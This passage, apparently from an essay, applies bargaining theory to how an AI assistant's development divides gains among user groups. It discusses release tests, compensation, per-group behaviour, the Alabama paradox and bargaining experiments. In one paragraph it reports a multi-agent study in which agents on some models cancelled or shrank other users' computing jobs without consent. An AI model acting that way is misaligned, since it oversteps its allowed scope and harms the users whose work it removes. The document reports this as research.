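Suppose the groups have agreed on an outcome in S, and the assistant then gains an ability. If disagreement now means that the developer leaves the assistant as it was, no group can lose, because none of the three solutions puts a group below its disagreement point.

But B may gain nothing from the growth. The Nash solution in S is (8, 6), which is still Pareto optimal in T and U. B could gain only if A lost, so the outcome stays at (8, 6) even when B's best outcome doubles to 20. B then gets 30 percent of its best outcome, whereas the Nash solution would guarantee it at least half if the groups bargained from (0, 0).

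If the first agreement is (6.67, 6.67), both groups can gain in T. A could get up to 7.5 without B losing, and B could get up to 7.78 without A losing. The boundary between these two outcomes is straight, so the Nash solution lies halfway along it, at (7.08, 7.22). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the same point, because it gives each group half of its largest possible gain.

The groups' outcome in U depends on when they first reached an agreement. In this table, they start from (0, 0) and then use each agreement as the fallback for the next.

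| Rule | First agreement in S | First agreement in T | First agreement in U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (8, 6) | (6.46, 8.70) | (5.71, 10) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (7.19, 7.41) | (7.24, 7.32) | (5.33, 10.67) |
| Egalitarian | (7.27, 7.27) | (7.27, 7.27) | (7.27, 7.27) |

The order in which the new abilities arrive also matters. Suppose the groups are at (6.67, 6.67) and the full review arrives before the short sourced answer. The feasible set grows from S straight to U, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (7.14, 7.5). The short sourced answer then adds nothing. If the short answer had come first, the groups would have ended up at (7.19, 7.41). So A wants the developer to work on the short answer first and B wants the full review first, although the assistant ends up with the same abilities either way.

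The groups would also fight harder over the first agreement, because its effects would last. Rachmilevitch points out that if an interim contract affects the final outcome, the parties may behave strategically and prefer not to sign one. A group that starts using the assistant later has no earlier agreement to protect it.

Because the method depends on history, it avoids the impossibility results for rules that use only the current options and a fixed fallback. In the example with three groups, C gets its full utility of 1 when only AC and BC are available. With that agreement as the fallback, C keeps its 1 when AB becomes available, and the outcome is still fully Pareto optimal. But if AB and AC had been available first, A would have kept 1 instead.

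### Step by step or all at once

The egalitarian solution gives the same result in every column of the table. From (6.67, 6.67), equal further gains lead to (7.14, 7.14) in T, which is also the egalitarian solution when the groups start from (0, 0). Kalai made this property an axiom, step-by-step negotiation. For a rule *f*, a fallback *d* and a set T that contains S, it requires that:

$$f(T,d)=f\big(T,\,f(S,d)\big)$$

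The axiom applies whenever T lets every group improve on the agreement in S. The right-hand side uses that agreement as the fallback, so it cannot give any group less. The left-hand side must therefore give every group at least what it had in S, even though it uses the original fallback. In these cases, a rule that satisfies the axiom protects groups without requiring a record of past agreements.

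Kalai used the axiom to single out the proportional solutions, which divide gains in a fixed ratio. Rachmilevitch's *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* (2021) shows that a weaker version is enough if small changes in the feasible set change the outcome only slightly.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions violate the axiom, but they come to agree with each other when growth is gradual. O’Neill, Samet and colleagues (2004), in *Bargaining with an agenda*, study feasible sets that expand continuously, with each agreement serving as the fallback for the next. Over a very short time, the new part of the feasible set near the last agreement is almost a triangle, like the one between (6.67, 6.67) and the boundary of T. Both rules choose the midpoint of its outer edge. If τ(*u*) is the time at which outcome *u* first becomes possible, each of *n* groups gains at the rate

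$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=\frac{1}{n}\times\frac{1}{\partial\tau/\partial u_i}$$

The second fraction is how fast group *i* would gain if it took all the benefit of the growth, so each group gets 1/*n* of that rate and no group loses. The path stays the same if a group's utility is measured in different units, or if one part of its scale is stretched more than another.

The path still depends on the order in which options appear. O'Neill and colleagues require consistency only along one given sequence of feasible sets, while Kalai requires the same answer whichever smaller set comes first. O'Neill and colleagues also assume that the whole boundary keeps moving outwards. In the move from S to T the boundary does not move at (8, 6), so their result does not protect B if the outcome stays there.

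Bargaining in steps does not protect groups from loss if the steps start again from the original fallback each time AI becomes more capable. In a procedure named after Howard Raiffa, the groups repeatedly move halfway from a provisional fallback to the best each could still get. In S they go from (0, 0) to (5, 5), then to (6.67, 6.25), and stop on the boundary at (7.08, 6.46). If they start again from (0, 0) in T, they stop at (6.77, 7.64), so A gets less than it did in S.

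The protection also covers only the parties who take part in the bargaining. *Almost-Nash Sequential Bargaining* (2023) describes a procedure for large groups in which two randomly chosen people bargain in each round, and their agreement becomes the fallback for the next pair. Neither of the two can do worse than the current fallback, but their agreement can leave anyone else in the group worse off.

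### Old models and release tests

A last agreement is a real fallback only if the developer would keep providing it. OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o shows that users can't count on this. The most direct way to provide a fallback is to keep an old model available, as Anthropic has done with Claude Opus 3, but the cost of serving old models limits how many a company can keep.

A simpler substitute is a release test that blocks an update if any group would do worse than it does now. This guarantees each group at least its current payoff but does not move the fallback. Suppose the groups are at (6.67, 6.67), the fallback is still (0, 0), and the developer applies the Nash solution in T subject to the test. A would fall to 6.25 without the test, so the test holds A at 6.67 while B rises to 7.78. If the last agreement were the fallback instead, both groups would gain.

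Tests also have to allow for noise. If a developer tests a hundred groups separately and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, an update that harms nobody has a 99 percent chance of failing at least one test if the errors are independent. Allowing small losses makes false alarms less likely, but small losses can add up. A group that loses 1 percent in each of twenty releases ends up 18 percent worse off, although every release passed. The developer can prevent this by comparing each new version with each group's best earlier result instead of its latest.

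A rule against losing any single correct answer would be too strict. None of the five updates that Sheng and Lu tested on programming problems would have passed it. A test of each group's overall results allows some answers to get worse if others improve enough to make up for it.

### Compensation

Groups could also pay each other. Suppose these payments transfer utility one for one, so that A gains one unit for every unit B gives up. The developer would then choose the behaviour with the largest total utility and let the groups divide it.

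| Feasible set | Behaviour used | Before payment | Payment | After payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | Old compromise | (8, 6) | A pays B 1 | (7, 7) |
| T | Short sourced answer | (5, 10) | B pays A 2.5 | (7.5, 7.5) |
| U | Full review | (0, 20) | B pays A 10 | (10, 10) |

All three solutions choose these equal shares, because the groups can divide the total in any way and so have the same largest possible gain. Adding options cannot lower the largest total, so no group loses.

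This requires more than the ability to send money. Gugl and Leroux (2009), in *Share the Gain, Share the Pain?*, call transferable utility a very strong assumption, because it rules out diminishing returns and risk aversion. They show that a weaker condition is enough for the Nash solution. If the boundary of the feasible set always has the form

$$g_A(u_A)+g_B(u_B)=M$$

where *g*_A and *g*_B are fixed, increasing and convex functions and only *M* changes, then all groups gain or lose together. With the fallback at zero, the Nash solution equalises *u* × *g*′(*u*) across the groups. This quantity rises with *u*, so one group's utility cannot rise while the other's falls. Money with diminishing returns can satisfy the condition. For example, if each group's utility is the square root of the money it receives, the boundary is *u*_A² + *u*_B² = *M*.

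Even when transfers are possible, a change in the fallback can help one group and hurt the other. If B's fallback in S rises from 0 to 4, the surplus over the fallbacks drops from 14 to 10. B then gets 9 and A gets 5, so A loses 2.

Payments between users of an AI system would rarely be this simple. In U, the developer would give A an assistant that is useless to A, and a payment worth as much to A as the behaviour it likes best. Users don't normally pay one another, so the developer would have to arrange this through prices, for example by charging B more and giving A a discount. But if the developer can't check who belongs to which group, everyone has a reason to claim to be in A.

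The developer also has to know what the behaviours are worth to each party. In the model in *Additive rules for the quasi-linear bargaining problem*, the efficient decision is the one with the largest total willingness to pay, and each party has a reason to misstate how much it would pay. If B says the full review is worth only 16, the developer still chooses it, but B pays 8 instead of 10 and ends up with 12.

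A payment may also lose some of its value on the way to A. For example, a discount on a service that A barely uses is worth less to A than it costs to provide. Starting from the full review, the developer can instead help A by using the old compromise more often, in which case B loses 1.75 units for each unit A gains. If a payment loses more than about 43 percent of its value, changing the assistant's behaviour is the better way to help A.

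### A separate behaviour for each group

Much of the conflict in the running example disappears if A can have the blunt behaviour while B has the careful one. The outcome is then (10, 10) in S and T, and (10, 20) in U once B switches to the full review. Each group chooses from its own list of behaviours, and a longer list can't make its best option worse. The groups don't need a bargaining rule, and a strictly egalitarian one would harm B in U by holding it at 10 to keep the gains equal.

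The assistant has to know which group it is serving. If it guesses correctly with probability *p* and the wrong behaviour is worth nothing, A and B each get 10*p* in S. This is better than the shared outcome of (6.67, 6.67) only if the assistant guesses correctly more than two thirds of the time. Letting users choose removes the need to guess, but many may never change the default.

Some AI behaviour also has to be the same for everybody. A limit on help with dangerous requests does little good if anyone can switch it off, so people have to share one limit even if they disagree about where it should be.

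Separate behaviours also fail to protect a group that is affected by what others choose. Suppose A's blunt answers reduce B's payoff by 3 units, perhaps because A's members spread bad medical advice. The outcome in S is then (10, 7). If a new, blunter behaviour is worth 12 to A but reduces B's payoff by 5 instead of 3, A will switch to it and B will fall to 5, even though B can still choose from all the behaviours it had before.

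Limited capacity creates a similar problem. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single AI agent serving several users with teams in which each user had their own agent. In one set of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64 percent of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30 percent if they could message each other and 7 percent if they could not.

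Selfishness was only part of the problem. In teams of another model, Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent as the teams grew from four agents to sixteen. Agents running some other models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent several times per run, although those runs usually scored higher. These scores measure the total value of the work, so they don't show how many users would have been better off with the shared agent.

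Shared instructions can close the gap between separate agents and a single agent. In a simulated clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate of separate Opus 5 agents rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the single agent's 84.3 percent. But the separate agents still needed a common rule for dividing scarce appointments, which these instructions supplied.

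Separate agents may still behave alike, because many run on the same model. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave groups of 50 GPT agents a routing tip and warned them that others might follow it. The agents crowded onto one road and left the alternative nearly empty. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the average journey took 80 minutes for the agents and 44 for the people, so anyone who had sent an agent would, on average, have fared worse than those who chose for themselves.

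## Which guarantee would give people reason to trust continued AI development?

A group that expects to lose when AI becomes more capable has a reason to oppose it. When the short sourced answer becomes possible, the options grow from S to T, and A's utility under the Nash solution falls from 8 to 6.25. A would therefore give up anything less than 1.75 units of utility to stop the developer from adding that behaviour. Its members could campaign against the release, or quietly withhold something the developer needs, such as feedback on draft answers.

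A party can sometimes gain by bringing less to the bargain. Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello (2021), in *Bargaining Under Liquidity Constraints*, study a buyer and a seller who must agree on how much the seller will produce and how much the buyer will pay. More agreements are possible when the buyer brings more money. Yet under the Nash solution with equal bargaining power, the buyer gains 58.2 points with 60 tokens and only 51.5 with 315. A buyer who expects this would rather bring 60, which lowers the total gain from 103 points to 91.5 and the seller's gain from 51.5 to 33.3. Under the egalitarian solution, extra money never reduces the buyer's gain, so the buyer has no such reason to bring less.

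A group also has to foresee the loss, and it may oppose development that would benefit it. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 43 percent of US adults thought AI would harm them personally and 24 percent thought it would benefit them. Among AI experts, 76 percent expected to benefit. The question did not distinguish being worse off than today from being worse off than in a world without AI, and a developer would need a different guarantee to address each.

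### The Alabama paradox

The US House of Representatives once faced a similar problem in dividing seats among the states. For most of the second half of the nineteenth century, Congress used a method that Alexander Hamilton had proposed, though not strictly. Under this method, each state has a quota, its exact proportional share of the seats. Each state first receives the whole number in its quota, and the remaining seats go to the states with the largest fractions left over.

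On 25 October 1881 C. W. Seaton, chief clerk of the Census Office, wrote to Congress that Alabama would get 8 seats in a House of 299 but only 7 in a House of 300. The Congressional Research Service's *The House of Representatives Apportionment Formula* gives Alabama's quota as 7.646 for 299 seats and 7.671 for 300. The extra seat multiplies every quota by 300/299, which adds more to a large state's quota than to a small one's. The fractional parts of Illinois's and Texas's quotas therefore overtook Alabama's, and each of those states gained a seat. Because the House had grown by only one seat, Alabama lost its eighth.

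WhyDoMath's *Political Calculus* has a simpler example, with states of 44, 44 and 12 people. With three seats, the quotas are 1.32, 1.32 and 0.36, and each state gets one seat. A fourth seat raises the quotas to 1.76, 1.76 and 0.48. The two large states now have the larger fractional parts, so they get two seats each and the small state gets none.

Young, an economist who has written about the history of apportionment, says the paradox led Congress to replace the method. But the American Mathematical Society describes the change as only partly a reaction to the paradox and similar oddities.

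The timing supports the weaker claim, because Congress kept the method for about twenty years after Seaton's letter. Caulfield explains in *Apportioning Representatives in the United States Congress* that Congress chose House sizes of 325 in the 1880s and 356 in the 1890s because Hamilton's method and Daniel Webster's rival method gave the same result at those sizes. Such a size was harder to find after the 1900 census. As the House grew from 382 to 391 seats, Maine's allocation would have switched between 3 and 4 five times. Colorado would have had 3 seats at every size from 350 to 400 except 357, where it would have had 2. The chair of the responsible House committee, an opponent of Colorado's Populists, proposed 357.

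The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy quotes Representative John Littlefield's protest: "God help the State of Maine when mathematics reach for her". Congress rejected the proposal and adopted Webster's method in 1901. The Congressional Research Service dates the change to 1911, but Congress was then renewing a method it had already used. So the paradox discredited Hamilton's method, but Congress dropped the method only when particular states stood to lose seats and one politician tried to exploit this.

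Webster's method divides every state's population by the same number and rounds each result to the nearest whole number. Filling a larger House requires a smaller divisor, which raises every state's result, so no state can lose a seat. A method with this property can still depart from proportional shares. According to Young, Thomas Jefferson's method, which also uses a common divisor but always rounds down, would have given California 55 seats in 2001, although its proportional share was 52.45.

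In 1901 Congress also set the House at 386 seats so that no state would have fewer than in the last apportionment. Webster's method already ensured that no state would lose a seat because the House grew, but a state could still have lost seats because the states' populations had changed.

Alabama never lost a seat to the paradox, because Congress chose a different House size. The states could object in advance because the formula and the populations were public, and clerks had calculated the result for dozens of possible House sizes. Users of an AI assistant have no such table, but a developer could provide one by publishing its rule and showing what each group would get if the AI gained various new abilities.

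### What bargainers do when the options grow

Duffy and colleagues tested their trading model on students at the University of California, Irvine. In each of fifteen sessions, five buyers and five sellers bargained for up to 30 two-minute rounds, with a new random partner each round. Every buyer had 30, 60 or 315 tokens, depending on the session. The table shows the buyer's gain in points, and the predictions assume equal bargaining power.

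| Buyer's tokens | Nash prediction | Egalitarian prediction | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 54.4 | 26.0 | 28.1 |
| 60 | 58.2 | 41.7 | 42.1 |
| 315 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.1 |

Buyers gained more each time the feasible set grew, as they would under the egalitarian solution. But with 30 tokens, a successful pair gained 53.2 points in total on average, less than the 74.0 they would have gained under the Nash solution.

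Buyers first proposed agreements that favoured themselves, then made concessions as the round went on. Duffy and colleagues conclude that bargaining produced the equal split, not an inherent desire for fairness. But both fallbacks were zero, so equal gains were also equal payoffs, and the players could see each other's payoffs. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether people care about monotonicity itself or find equal payoffs an easy place to stop bargaining. Each buyer also had the same amount of money throughout, so nobody had to choose whether to accept or resist growth.

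Equal splits are less attractive when another allocation has a clearly larger total. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining*, let pairs choose among a few fixed allocations. According to Duffy and colleagues' summary of the results, a substantial proportion chose an unequal allocation with a larger total over an equal one that was also Pareto optimal.

Other experiments test the axioms directly. In *Two-person bargaining*, Nydegger and Owen (1974) had thirty pairs bargain under three sets of conditions. The pairs respected symmetry and independence of irrelevant alternatives but constantly violated scale invariance, perhaps because the bargainers compared their gains whenever they could.

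*On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) reports a larger test with 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo. Pairs had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs earned them real money. The twelve versions of the problem differed in how many eggs each person's hens laid, how many hens each person would get without an agreement, and whether one person paid a tax on high earnings.

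When all hens laid one egg and both fallbacks were 30 hens, about 90 percent of pairs agreed on 75 hens each. Scale invariance requires the same division if one farmer's hens lay two eggs, because that only changes the units in which this farmer values hens. But when one farmer's hens did lay two eggs, the most common agreement equalised total earnings. It gave that farmer 50 hens and the other 100, so both earned 100. The egalitarian solution equalises gains over the fallbacks, so it would have given them earnings of 120 and 90, because the more productive farmer's 30 fallback hens were worth twice as much as the other's.

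Overall, 45.5 percent of agreements gave equal payoffs. The Nash solution matched 27.7 percent, the egalitarian solution 24.4 percent and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution 12.7 percent. Some agreements matched more than one rule.

The tax tests monotonicity. In two versions of the problem, it was high enough to rule out the agreement pairs usually reached without it. The taxed farmer earned over 10 units less, as individual monotonicity predicts, though one of the four comparisons, in Paris, showed no significant difference. Navarro and Veszteg conclude that the data support monotonicity.

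But their regression also shows that the other farmer earned nine or ten units more when the tax applied. Lifting the tax makes new outcomes possible and removes none, so the untaxed farmer lost those units, on average, when the set of possible outcomes grew. Individual monotonicity allows this loss because the taxed farmer's best outcome improves, but strong monotonicity rules it out. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the weaker guarantee and some evidence against the stronger one, whereas the results of Duffy and colleagues fit both.

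*On welfarism and scale invariance* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2025) found support for scale invariance only when the relevant information was private, so that people couldn't see each other's payoffs. Users of an AI assistant seldom know how much other groups gain from it, so they may not press for equal gains as people do in laboratory experiments. They also can't tell whether the developer has divided the gains as it promised.

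### What each guarantee promises

Suppose A has 7.14 units in T when the full review arrives and the options grow to U. Five possible guarantees give A very different assurances about what happens next.

| Guarantee | Least A can get in U | What A must know to check it |
|---|---|---|
| No loss at any step | 7.14 | Its own utility before and after |
| No loss while other groups' best outcomes stay the same | No minimum | B's best outcome before and after |
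| At least half of its best outcome | 5 | Its own best outcome |
| No worse off than without an agreement | 0 | What it would have without the assistant |
| A gain in the long run | No minimum yet | Its own utility at some later date |

A can check a guarantee of **no loss at any step** without knowing anything about B. A doesn't have to accept the developer's choice of units either, as long as they stay fixed. If the developer later changed them and this left A worse off, A would notice. But A would still need help to find the cause, since its utility could also fall because the developer had retired an old behaviour.

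The disadvantage falls mainly on B, which gains only 0.13 units from the full review under the egalitarian solution. If B would lose more than that by helping to develop the review, it won't help. A rule that removes A's reason to oppose growth can therefore also weaken B's reason to contribute to it.

The trading model shows the same conflict. Duffy and colleagues calculated how much buyers and sellers would trade if buyers chose how much money to carry and gave up interest on it. The ideal quantity is 4.

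| Interest rate | Quantity under Nash | Quantity under egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.17 | 4.00 |
| 3% | 1.53 | 2.70 |
| 13% | 0.76 | 0.43 |

The egalitarian solution leads to more trade when carrying money costs little, because buyers don't fear having too much of it. But the Nash solution gives buyers with little money a larger share of the gains, so it does better when carrying money is expensive. Whether a guarantee against loss encourages development may likewise depend on how much the contributors have to spend.

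If the last agreement becomes the fallback for the next negotiation, all three rules guarantee that A won't lose as AI becomes more capable, but A might then keep most of an early advantage.

**No loss while other groups' best outcomes stay the same.** The philosopher David Gauthier gave the best-known moral defence of the rule behind this guarantee, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He measured a party's concession as the fraction of its largest possible gain that it gives up:

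$$\frac{a_i-u_i}{a_i-d_i}$$

Gauthier argued that rational bargainers would make the largest of these concessions as small as possible, because nobody can expect others to concede more than they themselves would in the same position. For two parties, this leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, in which each group concedes 29 percent in T and 47 percent in U.

A could object that its own demands haven't grown, and that it has to concede more only because B can now hope for more. Gauthier's argument is about what to accept in a single bargain, so it doesn't give A a claim to what it had in the previous one. The guarantee is also hard to check, because B has a reason to exaggerate its best outcome. And it seldom applies if new abilities keep improving some group's best outcome.

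The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both guarantee A **at least half of its best outcome**. This holds for any growth that keeps the old options, and A can check it if A knows the best outcome the assistant could give it. With a hundred groups, though, the guarantee is only 1 percent, which would reassure few people, if any.

Defenders of the Nash solution can also tell A that it is always Pareto optimal, with any number of groups, so the developer never has to make the assistant worse for one group merely to keep a promise to another. The solution also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, so A has no reason to oppose research into behaviours that the developer will never use. Bargainers respected this axiom in both Nydegger and Owen's experiment and the larger one in Paris and Tokyo. The egalitarian solution satisfies it too.

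When A loses under the Nash solution, the justification is that B's percentage gain is larger than A's percentage loss. A can't check this without B's figures, so it has to trust the developer's estimate of B's gain, even though the developer is using that estimate to justify A's loss.

All three solutions guarantee that each group is **no worse off than without an agreement**, so requiring this rules out none of them. The guarantee would still allow A to fall from 7.14 to almost zero. It also becomes harder to check as people stop using the alternatives and forget what they were worth.

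AI could also make the alternatives worse. Gauthier's theory partly addresses this, because he did not let people bargain from advantages they had gained by making others worse off. If a developer's products had destroyed B's alternatives, B could argue that its fallback should be what it had before. Someone would then have to estimate how much of the damage those products had caused.

Bargainers do not always insist on this guarantee. In one version of the hen experiment, one person would have earned 180 without an agreement and the other 30. Fewer than half of the agreements gave both people at least their fallback. Many of the people with the better fallback accepted less than they could have had by walking away, and these agreements were more equal than the rest. But no pair chose equal payoffs when that would have left the favoured person 62 percent below their fallback.

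Hicksian optimism, the hope that everyone eventually gains despite losses along the way, places the fewest restrictions on the developer. But people need a reason to trust the developer before the losses begin, and they can test a promise of long-run gains only afterwards. A deadline would help. For example, the developer could promise that any group made worse off by a release will be better off than before within two years, by a measure named in advance.

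### Protecting the worst-off position

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that inequalities in wealth and similar goods are just only if they benefit the people who have least. An AI assistant that followed this principle would make the worst-off group's position as good as possible. Rawls intended the principle for a society's basic institutions, so it applies less directly to an AI assistant.

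The principle protects whichever group is worst off, and that group can change over time. Suppose the developer has one behaviour, worth 9 to A and 4 to B on a common scale, and then adds another, worth 5 to A and 6 to B. If it uses the new behaviour in five out of six conversations, both groups get an average of 5.67. The lowest utility rises from 4 to 5.67, but A loses 3.33. The egalitarian solution would have avoided this loss only by holding A at 4 from the start.

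Rawls would say that A has no valid complaint, because its earlier advantage was fair only while nothing better was possible for B. This is a reasonable view of justice, but it gives A no reason to welcome the new behaviour.

Another part of Rawls's theory supports A in the move from T to U. Rawls thought people must be able to keep an agreement willingly, and that having to accept worse prospects so that others can have more strains their commitment. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, if the units are comparable, A gives up part of an equal share so that B can have twice as much as A.

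Rawls also compared people's positions by goods such as income and opportunities instead of utility, partly so that everyone could see how they stood. A developer could similarly publish each group's error rates, refusal rates and prices, which groups could check more easily than an estimate of utility. But these figures would leave out some losses, because an answer can be accurate and cheap without being the kind A wanted.

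### Would a guarantee create trust?

Of the five guarantees, the guarantee that no group loses at any step gives existing users the strongest reason for trust, because it covers all growth that keeps the old options and each group can check it against its own experience. But it would offer little reassurance without a credible commitment to keep those options and not change the units.

There is no evidence on whether such a promise would make people trust a developer more. The bargaining experiments measured what people agreed to, not whether they trusted anyone, and surveys of expected gains don't include questions about formal guarantees.

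Researchers could test this by adapting the trading experiment. They could tell participants which rule will divide the gains, then let them vote on whether to enlarge the feasible set, or let buyers decide how much money to bring. Only some participants would receive a guarantee, and only some would see their partners' payoffs. If the guarantee made people more willing to accept growth even when they couldn't see what others received, that would be the first direct evidence that it creates trust.
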